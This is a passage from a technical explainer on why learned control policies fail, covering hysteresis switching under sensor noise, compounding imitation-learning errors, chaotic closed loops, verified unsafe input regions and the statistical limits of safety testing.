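Smaller errors do affect fewer vehicles. If the boundary runs exactly along $y = 0$, an error of at most 0.1 can mislead only vehicles within 0.1 of it, a band covering about 7 per cent of the area's width. With errors of at most 0.001, the band covers 0.07 per cent. The mathematical result also concerns the worst sequence of errors, and ordinary sensor noise will usually be less harmful. If the errors are random and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, a vehicle at $y = 0.05$ gets a reading on the correct side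 75 per cent of the time, so it tends to drift away from the line.

### Delaying the switch

De Priester and colleagues propose a remedy called HyRL, which adds a memory variable $q$ that records which way the vehicle is passing. They first train an ordinary policy, find its critical points and divide the state space there into two halves. Then they simulate the system backwards in time from near the critical points to extend each half across the dividing line, so that the halves overlap. They train a separate policy on each extended half, one that always passes on the left and one that always passes on the right. The variable $q$ determines which policy is active, and it changes only when the vehicle leaves that policy's region.

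Engineers call this kind of delayed switching *hysteresis*. For example, a thermostat may turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that small fluctuations around 20 degrees have no effect. The argument about the ring of vehicles no longer applies, because position alone does not determine the action. Two vehicles in the same place can go opposite ways if their values of $q$ differ.

HyRL steered the vehicle past the obstacle from all five starting offsets tested (0, ±0.055 and ±0.15), with the same noise that had made the DQN policy crash. From both 0.055 and −0.055, the initial value of $q$ determined whether the vehicle went left or right, so the two regions must overlap by at least 0.11. De Priester and colleagues consider this sufficient because it exceeds the noise magnitude of 0.1.

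This condition seems too weak if errors can go both ways. Suppose the overlap runs from −0.055 to 0.055 and the vehicle is at 0. A reading of −0.1 would switch it to passing on the right, and a reading of 0.1 would switch it back. To rule this out, the overlap must be at least 0.2 wide, twice the largest error. The actual overlap may well be that wide, since the starts only give a lower bound on its width.

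The paper's other experiment has a much larger margin. A point on a circle has to move to a target position, and from the opposite side of the circle it can equally well go clockwise or anticlockwise. Under noise of 0.1, a PPO-trained policy that outputs a continuous command left the point stuck there, whereas HyRL moved it to the target. The overlap here was 0.26π radians, or about 0.82.

### Cost and scale

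De Priester and colleagues argue that training the two additional policies takes no longer than the original training, because both start from the policy already trained and neither has to learn an abrupt change of direction. This is plausible, but they do not support it with measured training times, and the search for critical points takes additional time.

In *MultiHyRL*, De Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024) extended the method to many obstacles. Their vehicle observes the distance and direction to its target, along with a small overhead image of its surroundings. They trained the policies with a single obstacle and used a change of coordinates to apply them to the others. A second memory variable records which obstacle the vehicle is avoiding.

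Simulations with eight and ten obstacles compared MultiHyRL with an ordinary PPO policy. Even without noise, PPO got stuck in front of an obstacle from a few starts because its output is continuous, as in the $\tanh$ example. With noise in the measured position, the measured orientation or both, it got stuck from many more. The noise changed sign at every step, which is close to the worst case for a policy without memory. MultiHyRL reached the target from every tested start under all four noise settings, although its paths were typically slightly longer than PPO's when there was no noise.

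The researchers also argue that training against adversarial noise cannot solve this problem, because the resulting policy still has no memory. The argument is convincing for policies that respond only to the current observation. A recurrent network, which passes information from one step to the next, could in principle learn to delay switching by itself, but ordinary training does not guarantee this.

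MultiHyRL scales well with the number of obstacles, but only if they are far enough apart for the vehicle to see one at a time. On a crowded street, several choices between left and right would overlap, which the method does not cover. The noise in the tests shifted the position from which the simulator drew the image, but did not include blur or other faults in the image itself.

Finding the critical points may be a bigger obstacle to wider use. The algorithm lays a grid over the state space, simulates pairs of trajectories that start close together around each grid point, and keeps the points where the pairs diverge. With 20 values for each of the vehicle's three state variables, the grid has 8,000 points. At the same resolution, a grid for a drone with 12 state variables would have about $4 \times 10^{15}$ points. The algorithm also needs a simulator that can start in any state. De Priester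 and colleagues suggest using stored training trajectories when no such simulator is available, but these have to cover the critical areas well.

Hand-designed controllers can avoid the search. Berkane and colleagues prove that their controller brings a vehicle to the target from every permitted start, past any number of separate ellipsoidal obstacles, in two or more dimensions. The controller requires the shape and position of each obstacle, and they model the vehicle as a point that can move in any direction. Murillo-González and Poveda combined a hand-designed switch with a neural network that estimates position from camera images. In simulation, the vehicles still got around a single obstacle when noise affected the positions and one robot's camera failed half the time. They left guarantees for several obstacles to future work.

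### Averaging a left and a right demonstration

Imitation learning can produce a similar failure without any sensor noise. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset passed an obstacle on the left, with $u = 1$, and half on the right, with $u = -1$, from the same position. A common training method, regression, chooses the action $a$ that minimises the average squared difference from the demonstrations:

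$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 = a^2 + 1.$$

The minimum is at $a = 0$, so the policy drives straight into the obstacle, which no driver did. If a share $p$ of the drivers passed on the left, the policy outputs the mean, $2p - 1$. Because $|u|$ must be at least 0.5, as required earlier, the policy gets past the obstacle only if at least three quarters of the drivers chose the same side. Imitation errors that grow over time are a separate problem.

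*Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced a widely used alternative for robots. The policy starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into an action that fits the observation. Different random numbers can lead to different actions, so the same policy can go left on one occasion and right on another without averaging the two. It also predicts a sequence of future actions together, so it is less likely to start turning left and then switch to right a moment later. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) still describes averaging demonstrations, which leads to suboptimal or unsafe results, as the limitation that diffusion policies overcome.

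Averaging may be less common in practice than this explanation implies. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared regression policies with flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, on 28 robot benchmarks. With the same network architecture, the two performed about equally on most tasks. Flow policies did clearly better on only a few tasks that require high precision, such as inserting a part.

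The researchers also looked for distinct actions in states where they should be easiest to find. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and when the robot is on the block's axis of symmetry, going left or right works equally well. All the actions they sampled from the flow policy there went to the same side. *Consistency Policy* (2024), a faster version of a diffusion policy, also favoured one side in Push-T and still performed well.

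In another test, Pan and colleagues replaced the flow policy's action with the average of 64 samples. The success rate fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 in Push-T and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Tool-Hang, one of the precision tasks. If the samples had been split between left and right, averaging them should have ruined performance.

Their explanation is that robot observations contain many numbers and datasets contain few demonstrations, so two demonstrators rarely do opposite things in nearly the same situation. The network can therefore fit one action to one observation and the opposite action to a nearby one. In an artificial example with two actions in the same state, regression averaged them, while the flow policy learned both. Averaging can therefore cause failures, but only when the network cannot distinguish between conflicting demonstrations. This should be more likely when a policy observes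 little more than its sideways offset, or when a dataset covers the same situation many times.

Networks that avoid averaging in this way switch sharply between the two actions, like the $\tanh$ policy with a large $k$. Pan and colleagues measured how strongly each policy's action changed between nearby observations, and regression policies were steeper than flow policies in all five comparisons. In Push-T, for example, the values were 0.90 for regression and 0.45 for flow when the policies observed the state directly. Both kinds of policy can still alternate between actions when noise moves the observation back and forth across the boundary. Carrying out several predicted actions before taking the next observation gives the robot fewer chances to change direction, but also delays its response to anything unexpected.

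## How one wrong action grows into a failure

The vehicle that crashed into the obstacle had switched between left and right many times. Sometimes a single wrong action causes a failure, but most wrong actions do no damage. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, chooses an action ten times a second and should start braking 40 metres from the obstacle. If it misreads one image and continues for another step, it brakes at 38 metres and stops 13 metres away, still well outside the 5-metre limit.

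The car could wrongly continue for five steps and still stop in time, because it only reaches the last possible braking point, 30 metres, after the fifth. After a sixth wrong action, it could no longer stop in time. If each action had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of six wrong actions in a row would be one in a trillion. A misplaced decision boundary makes such runs far more likely, because a policy that wrongly continues at 40 metres will probably do the same at 38 and 36.

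### The point of no return

The losing set contains every state from which no sequence of actions can avoid the unsafe set. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) gives the example of a car travelling too fast to avoid a collision by braking. In the running example, the losing set consists of the states in which the car is closer to the obstacle than the minimum of $v^2/16 + 5$ metres worked out earlier.

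At 20 metres per second, the car enters this set by continuing from 31 to 29 metres. Even if the policy then brakes as hard as it can at every step, the car crosses the 5-metre limit two seconds later at 4 metres per second. All twenty actions in those two seconds are correct, so someone who reviewed only that part of the recording would miss the policy's mistake.

Because of this delay, a safety filter that blocks every action whose next state is unsafe would intervene too late. At 20 metres per second the car covers 2 metres per step, so the filter would not act until the car was less than 7 metres from the obstacle, but the car needs 25 metres to stop. A filter that blocked every action leading into the losing set would work, but engineers would have to know that set. The car's losing set has a simple formula because the car's motion is simple, but in general, as Kresse and colleagues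 point out, computing the set exactly can take an impractical amount of time. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve it in every case.

### Counting mistakes over a long run

Imitation learning has the best-known theory of how errors accumulate. The learner trains on states that the expert visited, but its own mistakes can take it elsewhere. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two bounds on the damage. Let a run last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability per step that the learner chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ in the states that the expert visits. Then

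$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

To see why, consider the learner's first mistake. Until then it has visited the same states as the expert, so the probability that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, the error rate at that step. Afterwards the learner may be in states it never saw in training, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

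$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = T^2\epsilon.$$

The extra cost can reach this size if the learner makes all its mistakes on the first step and never recovers, like a car that leaves the road at the first bend and stays in the ditch.

The other bound measures $\epsilon$ in the states that the learner itself visits. Imagine that the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Handing the learner one more step changes the total cost only through that one action. Adding up these changes from $t=0$ to $t=T$ gives

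$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t}\big[Q_t^*(s,\pi(s)) - Q_t^*(s,\pi^*(s))\big] \le uT\epsilon.$$

Here $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of the learner's states at step $t$, and $Q_t^*(s,a)$ is the remaining cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the expert take over. Lower is better, unlike the reward scores earlier. The number $u$ is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause under these conditions. It is small if the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, but can be as large as $T$ if some mistakes are irreversible.

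With an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the first bound allows an extra cost of $1{,}000^2 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$. No run of 1,000 steps can cost more than that, so the bound would hold even for a policy that failed at every step. The second bound is $u \times 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = u$. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 5, the learner's extra cost is at most 5.

Losses can still be large when the first bound is vacuous. If every mistake were permanent and mistakes occurred independently with probability 0.001 per step, the expected cost would be about 368 out of 1,000. The second bound is no better than the first if $u$ is close to 1,000, and one visited state next to the losing set is enough to make $u$ that large. The sum in the derivation is more informative than the bound because it weights each error by its actual cost. Continuing for one step too long has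 almost no effect on the car at 60 metres, but it causes the crash at 31 metres.

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation) to lower the learner's error rate in the states it visits itself. In each round, the learner runs its current policy, the expert labels the visited states with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. After roughly $uT$ rounds, the extra cost grows with $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate of the best available policy on all the states visited during the rounds.

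Later theory is more favourable to plain imitation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake, and proves that querying the expert does not help in the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the loss can grow only linearly with $T$ if the expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same policy at every step. The learner must also train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability, and its network must be able to represent the expert's policy.

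Foster and colleagues' proof bounds the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, whereas the older analysis adds up a separate probability for every step. In their experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, longer runs did not increase the learner's shortfall relative to the achievable reward. They accept that a given per-step error can produce a shortfall of $T^2\epsilon$, which happens in problems with as few as three states, but they show that a learner can often get a smaller error from the same demonstrations.

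### Exponential growth in a stable system

All these bounds treat an action as either right or wrong, which makes little sense for a steering angle. If the expert steers 2.00 degrees and the learner 2.01, that counts as a mistake. The learner will make such mistakes at practically every step, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1 however small the differences are. With continuous actions, the important question is whether a small deviation dies out or grows.

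Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that it can grow exponentially even under conditions that look harmless. They call a system stable if the effects of past differences fade exponentially. For two trajectories with states $x_t, x'_t$ and actions $u_t, u'_t$, there must be constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that

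$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

With $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, for example, a push of 1 centimetre leaves a difference of less than 1 millimetre after 22 steps.

The theorem assumes that the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and that the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic. The learner sees only demonstrations, does not know the dynamics, and must return a "simple" policy. A simple policy is smooth and depends only on the current state, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state.

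Under these assumptions, there is a family of problems in which $n$ demonstrations allow a learner to match the expert, in the expert's own states, to within about $\epsilon_n$. Yet for every learning algorithm that returns simple policies, some problem in the family leads to an extra cost of at least

$$C_2 \min\left\{1.05^T\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

when the policy runs for $T$ steps. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 131 after 100 steps and over 17,000 after 200. The growth stops at a cap set by $L$, which limits how steep the policy can be, and $M$, which limits how sharply it can bend.

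A pair of two-variable systems from the proof explains how copying a good expert can make a stable system unstable. Let $x$ be a deviation that should stay at zero and $y$ a second quantity that influences it. The learner does not know which of these systems it faces (a second control, left out here, makes no difference to the argument):

| System | Next $x$ | Next $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1.4x + 0.6y + u$ | $-0.6x + 0.2y$ |
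| B | $-0.9x + 0.6y + u$ | $0.2y$ |

With no control ($u=0$), deviations die out in both systems. In system A, $x$ alone would grow by 40 per cent per step, but a positive $x$ drives $y$ below zero, and a negative $y$ lowers $x$.

In the relevant demonstrations $x$ starts at zero. The expert applies $u=-0.6y$, which cancels the influence of $y$ and keeps $x$ at exactly zero, so the two systems look identical. The learner copies this rule, but it has no data on what to do when $x$ is not zero. A smooth policy is nearly linear close to zero, so it amounts to $u=-0.6y+ax$ for some number $a$. By cancelling the influence of $y$, the learner has also removed the pull that made system A stable. Each step now multiplies $x$ by $1.4+a$ in system A and by $-0.9+a$ in system B:

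| Learner's choice of $a$ | Factor in A | Factor in B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 0 | −2.3 |
| −0.25 | 1.15 | −1.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0 |

The deviation shrinks in A only if $a$ lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and in B only if it lies between −0.1 and 1.9. No value satisfies both, and even the best compromise lets $x$ grow by 15 per cent per step in both systems. The full construction adds a part of the task that the learner cannot copy perfectly, which pushes $x$ slightly away from zero at the start. The theorem does not strictly cover ReLU networks, because they have kinks, but the same argument works within one linear region.

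If the dynamics may be unstable without the expert, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost can grow with $2^T\epsilon_n$ until it reaches a constant cap. At this rate, an error of one millionth grows about a millionfold in 20 steps. The result applies to every learner that learns only from demonstrations, even if its policy is random, changes abruptly or has memory. However, the theorem requires a state with many variables, about 61 for a run of 1,000 steps.

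### Ways to stop the growth

In the stable case, a policy can avoid the theorem's conclusion by breaking any of the three conditions for simplicity. In the example, it could alternate between $a=-1.4$ and $a=0.9$. One value brings $x$ to zero in system A and the other in system B, so the deviation disappears within two steps, after growing at most 2.3-fold. A policy with memory could use the last transition to identify which system it is in. A policy could also choose randomly between the two values at each step, or become extremely non-smooth by switching between them in ever narrower bands around $x=0$.

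Knowing the dynamics can also help, because the learner can then restrict itself to policies that keep the loop stable. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation is enough if the demonstrations spread widely around the expert's usual path, even when the system is unstable without control. The error then grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, apart from a small term for poorly covered states. In the example, demonstrations with $x$ slightly away from zero would show which correction the expert makes. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that adding noise to the expert's actions provides such data without repeated queries to the expert.

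The same paper recommends *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions and carries them out before observing the state again. If the system itself is stable, deviations shrink while the chunk runs. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on their difficult problem. With ordinary imitation, the error when running the policy rose during training, although the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies did better, and with chunks of four or eight actions the error did not grow exponentially. However, random commands outperformed every learned policy over long runs, so this problem is an unusually hard test.

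Real robots may not have the stability that chunking relies on. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to single actions in 12 simulated manipulation tasks and measured how the resulting deviations changed, usually over the next 24 steps. In most states the trend was too weak or too noisy to classify. In the rest, deviations grew more often than they shrank. At the median rate in the Square task, an error would grow by half in 24 steps. Even when the policy chose a new action at every step, growth rarely turned into clear shrinkage.

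The benefit of chunking also has a competing explanation. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while most robot policies receive only the last one or two images. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two kinds of simulated expert, one that used the past and one that acted only on the current state. For policies trained on the second kind, choosing a new action at every step worked best or nearly so. Policies given a long enough history did not need chunks. Zeng and colleagues conclude that accumulating errors matter, but less than the missing memory. The success of chunking on real robots is therefore only weak evidence that it works by limiting exponential error growth.

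### Chaotic closed loops

Reinforcement learning has no expert to depart from, but researchers can still measure whether small differences grow in the closed loop. They start two copies in nearly the same state and compare the trajectories. The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda_1$ is the average exponential rate at which the two separate. If they start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart, their distance after $t$ steps is roughly

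$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\,e^{\lambda_1 t}.$$

Strictly, $\lambda_1$ is the value that $\ln(\delta_t/\delta_0)/t$ approaches when the starting distance shrinks to zero and the run then becomes ever longer.

With an exponent of 0.1 per step, a difference of 0.0001 between two trajectories grows to 1 after $\ln(10{,}000)/0.1$, or about 92 steps. A sensor ten times as precise would postpone this by only 23 steps. If the exponent is negative, the trajectories converge.

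A system with several state variables has one Lyapunov exponent for each independent direction. If the largest exponent is positive but their sum is negative, nearby trajectories separate exponentially while the system's state stays within a bounded region. Such a system is *chaotic*, and its long-term course cannot be predicted without perfect knowledge of the starting state.

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured these exponents for soft actor-critic, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on the futures this model predicts. They trained three copies of each on seven simulated tasks: moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. As a baseline, they also ran each task with no actions.

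The baseline had an exponent of zero, so small differences neither grew nor shrank. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion in the walker and cheetah tasks. In the point-mass and pole tasks, soft actor-critic and TD3 made trajectories converge, while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. In one test with soft actor-critic, Young and Pugeault changed the starting angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees. The trajectories clearly differed after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably.

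They conclude that the policies directly influence the stability of the loop. This is true, but the baseline, a walker that takes no actions, does not show that a better policy could avoid the chaos. That walker presumably collapses and lies on the ground, where small differences have little chance to grow. Comparing the learned policies with a well-designed walking controller would separate the effect of the neural network from the effect of walking.

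To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault changed the training of Dreamer V3. At each update, its model imagines three possible futures from the same state, and the training loss now includes a penalty for how far they spread apart. The policy therefore learns to prefer actions whose consequences the model can predict. The average results without and with the penalty, rounded, were:

| Task | Exponent without | Exponent with | Reward without | Reward with |
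|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Pole, balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Pole, swing up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but became negative only for the point mass. For the standing walker, a difference of 0.0001 would take 141 steps to grow to 1, up from about 55.

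Young and Pugeault then added random noise to the observations in six of the tasks. The penalty improved the reward in four of them and made little difference for the standing walker and the cheetah. These gains did not closely match the changes in the exponents. The standing walker's exponent fell the most, but its reward under noise improved little, while the pole swing-up gained reward even though its exponent rose. The penalty may help in another way, such as by keeping the policy in states that its model predicts well. Some of the differences could also be due to chance, since each task had only three trained copies.

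### From chaos to danger

Young and Pugeault argue that safe behaviour is impossible to guarantee in a chaotic loop. This does not follow, because the exponent measures how quickly trajectories separate and contains no information about where they go. Suppose a walker's sideways lean, $z$, in units of 10 degrees, changes from one stride to the next according to

$$z_{t+1} = 1 - 2z_t^2.$$

This rule is chaotic, with an exponent of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per stride. A difference of 0.0001 in $z$ grows as large as the motion after about 13 strides. Yet if $z$ starts between −1 and 1, it stays there, so the lean never exceeds 10 degrees. If the walker falls only beyond 30 degrees, its gait is unpredictable in detail but safe. If the limit is 9.9 degrees, the same gait will soon lead to a fall, because the lean exceeds that limit about once every 11 strides on average.

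The experiments also include cases where chaos did little apparent harm. Among the Dreamer V3 policies trained without the penalty, the one for the standing walker had the highest exponent, but it earned an average of 973 out of a possible 1,000 points. With that average, up to 2.7 per cent of the runs could still have failed completely. In the point-mass and pole tasks, Dreamer V3's rewards converged even though its movements were mildly chaotic.

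A loop can also be dangerous without being chaotic. If the car's policy brakes only at 15 metres, two cars that start a metre apart brake at the same place and become more alike as they slow down. Both cross the 5-metre limit at more than 15 metres per second.

Chaos becomes a safety problem when the region the loop moves in touches the losing set. Differences too small to measure then determine which runs fail, so one successful run gives little assurance that another starting almost identically will succeed. Engineers can still prove a chaotic loop safe by showing that it cannot reach an unsafe state. Otherwise, they can run it many times to estimate how often it fails, though they cannot predict which runs will fail.

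## Why the errors lie in rare states and how testing finds them

The errors that remain after training are mostly in states the policy seldom visits, because training corrects errors there only weakly. Running the policy many times reveals fairly common failures but tends to miss these errors, so finding them takes a deliberate search.

### What training leaves undecided

Training lowers the average loss over the states in the training data. If region $i$ of the state space supplies a share $p_i$ of those states and the average loss there is $\ell_i$, the total is

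$$L = \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i.$$

A region that supplies one state in 100,000 adds just 0.00005 to the average loss, even if its own loss is 5. Eliminating that loss helps no more than lowering the loss on every other state by 0.00005. The three-unit network's false braking could therefore survive training if the data contained hardly any gaps between 50 and 70 metres.

In reinforcement learning, the shortage gets worse as the policy improves, because a better policy produces fewer examples of failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand, using just under 300,000 episodes each (an episode is one run from a starting state to its end). The median trained agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a whole training run at that level of skill would contain two or three falls. Reliability rose and fell during training, and the last version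 was not the safest. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to how rarely failures appear in the training data.

Far enough along any straight line out of the training data, a ReLU network just extends its last linear piece, because it has finitely many units and none of them switches any more. Suppose the braking data had stopped at 55 metres, and training had never produced the unit that switches on at 60. The formula $m = x - 5$ would then apply to every gap above 40 metres. The car would brake at 200 metres with a margin of 15, thirty times its margin at 55 metres, although nothing in the data supports braking there. A large margin is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned the right action.

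Preferred actions also keep changing during training. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical DQN run on Atari games, a single weight update changes the preferred action in about 10 per cent of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how an update based on a small batch of examples also changes the scores and actions in states outside the batch, and how these two kinds of change reinforce each other.

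Many of these flips may be harmless, since a tiny change can flip the action when two equally good actions have nearly the same score. The 2022 paper finds that churn helps the agent explore. Still, if one update can change a tenth of the preferred actions, the final boundary depends partly on when training happened to stop.

### Unsafe regions in agents that had never crashed

Corsi and colleagues looked for such leftover errors in agents that had passed a long test. In their grid game, the network receives the agent's noisy position, the target's position, and four sensor values that indicate obstacles in the neighbouring cells. It picks one of four directions. The agent collides only if it moves towards an obstacle that a sensor has detected, so a short list of forbidden moves covers every possible collision.

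They took five training runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights, and saved five versions of the agent from each. Every version then played 500 episodes of 200 to 300 steps, or about 120,000 actions. None of them collided. Next, the researchers used a verification program called ProVe, which splits the input space into ever smaller boxes and calculates for each box whether the network could choose a forbidden move. The *Adversarial Rate* is the volume of the unsafe boxes divided by the volume of the whole space analysed. Finally, they ran the agents again from states close to the unsafe inputs:

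| Seed | Target reached | Collisions, ordinary test | Adversarial Rate | Collisions near unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0 | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 91% | 0 | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 93% | 0 | 0.07% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 94% | 0 | 0.06% | 1.1% |

Corsi and colleagues' tables give the Adversarial Rate without a unit, but their text expresses it as a percentage. This fits the values for their second task, which go up to 6.5 and so cannot be fractions. The episodes that missed the target ended in endless loops, which did not count as unsafe. (The paper describes a minimum success rate of 95 per cent for these agents, but four of the five averages are below it.)

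The Adversarial Rate measures the size of the unsafe regions, so a rate of 0.05 per cent does not mean that 0.05 per cent of actions are unsafe. If the agents' inputs had been spread evenly over the space, 120,000 actions would have included 60 to 108 forbidden moves. Even if only one action in ten had taken place next to an obstacle, there would have been 6 to 11, and 25 clean records would be practically impossible. Either the agents visit the unsafe regions much less often than the size of these regions suggests, or some of the unsafe inputs never occur in the game. The collisions in the last column suggest that at least some unsafe inputs do occur.

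Obstacles appeared evenly across the grid, so no cell was harder than any other. Yet the unsafe inputs clustered in different cells for different seeds. Equally successful networks had evidently learned to handle the same rare situations differently. The unsafe regions also moved late in training, when performance hardly changed. Between updates 440 and 500 of one run, the rate of unsafe inputs fell from 0.069 to 0.029 in a cell near the bottom left and rose from 0.001 to 0.034 in a cell near the top right.

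Corsi and colleagues warn that further training to remove one unsafe region may create another. That is possible, but their data only show how regions move under ordinary training, and training aimed at the unsafe inputs might move them differently.

Their second task was robot navigation with 15 distance sensors, where a few collision rules could not cover every danger. The five agents collided in 1 to 2 per cent of ordinary episodes and in 17 to 23 per cent of episodes that began near unsafe inputs. When the researchers started four of the agents near the unsafe inputs of the fifth, those four collided in only 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, about the same as in ordinary tests. A list of one network's unsafe inputs is therefore little help in testing another, even if both had the same training.

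Larger networks had higher Adversarial Rates. Going from two layers of 32 units to six layers of 256 raised the average from 0.09 to 0.20 per cent in the grid game and from 1.69 to 4.59 per cent in navigation. Each average covers only four agents. Depth and width also increased together, so it is unclear which matters. The kind of unit made no consistent difference. Networks with smooth tanh units had higher rates than ReLU networks in the grid game but lower rates in navigation, so the results give little support to blaming one form of non-linearity.

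### What a clean test record proves

If a policy fails with probability $p$ per episode and the episodes are independent, it passes $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 500 episodes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.6 per cent. A policy that fails more often would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of failing during the test. Each of Corsi and colleagues' agents could therefore collide once in 170 episodes and still plausibly have a clean record. Counting single actions does not lower the limit, because three in 120,000 per action comes to the same 0.6 per cent over an episode of 240 actions. Successive actions are also far from independent.

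Driving needs much lower failure rates. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that accidents happen less than once per 100 million miles, its cars would have to drive 300 million miles without one. A hundred cars covering 1,000 miles a day would need about eight years, and the company would have to repeat the test for each new version of the network.

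*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) notes that the rarest events often matter most in deciding whether to release a vehicle, and that their frequency remains uncertain even after millions of test miles. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) adds that driving situations vary in so many ways that the few dangerous ones are also hard to find.

Crash-free tests can make the less safe policy look safer. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden compared two car-following networks in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*. Neither had crashed in ten simulated hours, and the one trained by imitation had kept a larger minimum distance from the car in front. When that car was replaced with one trained to cause collisions, the imitation network crashed 11,227 times and the other network 16 times.

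Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, reject random testing for safety verification because it leaves the points between the samples unchecked. Those gaps are a good reason not to treat random testing as proof, but the statistical bound still holds, because if unsafe points had a large total probability, the sample would probably have included some of them. The bound requires no assumption about the shape of the boundary or the number of inputs.

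It does require that the test situations come from the same distribution as those in use. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of failure from starting situation $x$, and let $w(x)$ be the number of times more likely $x$ is in use than in the test. If the test can produce every situation that occurs in use, then

$$p_{\text{use}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[w(x)f(x)] \le w_{\max}\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

Suppose an aircraft policy fails in 20 per cent of encounters between a slow drone and a fast jet, and in no others. If these make up one in 1,000 test encounters, the policy has a 90 per cent chance of passing 500 tests in a row. If they make up 30 per cent of encounters in use, it fails in 6 per cent of all encounters, ten times the 0.6 per cent bound from the test. Here $w_{\max}$ is 300, so the inequality gives an upper bound of 180 per cent on the failure rate in use, which is uninformative. Lowering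 that bound to 0.6 per cent would take 150,000 tests without a failure. If use includes situations that the test can never produce, no number of tests is enough.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues saved tests by predicting which starting situations would cause a failure. They used the standing humanoid and a car in the racing simulator TORCS. For the car, the starting situation was the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The finished agents failed too rarely to train a predictor, so the researchers learned from earlier versions of the same agents, which failed more often. The search works as follows:

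1. During training, record each starting situation, the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions and whether the agent failed.
2. Discard the beginning of training, when the agent fails very often.
3. Train a second network to predict failure from the other three items.
4. Draw 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, and run the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
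5. Repeat the fourth step with new draws until the agent fails.

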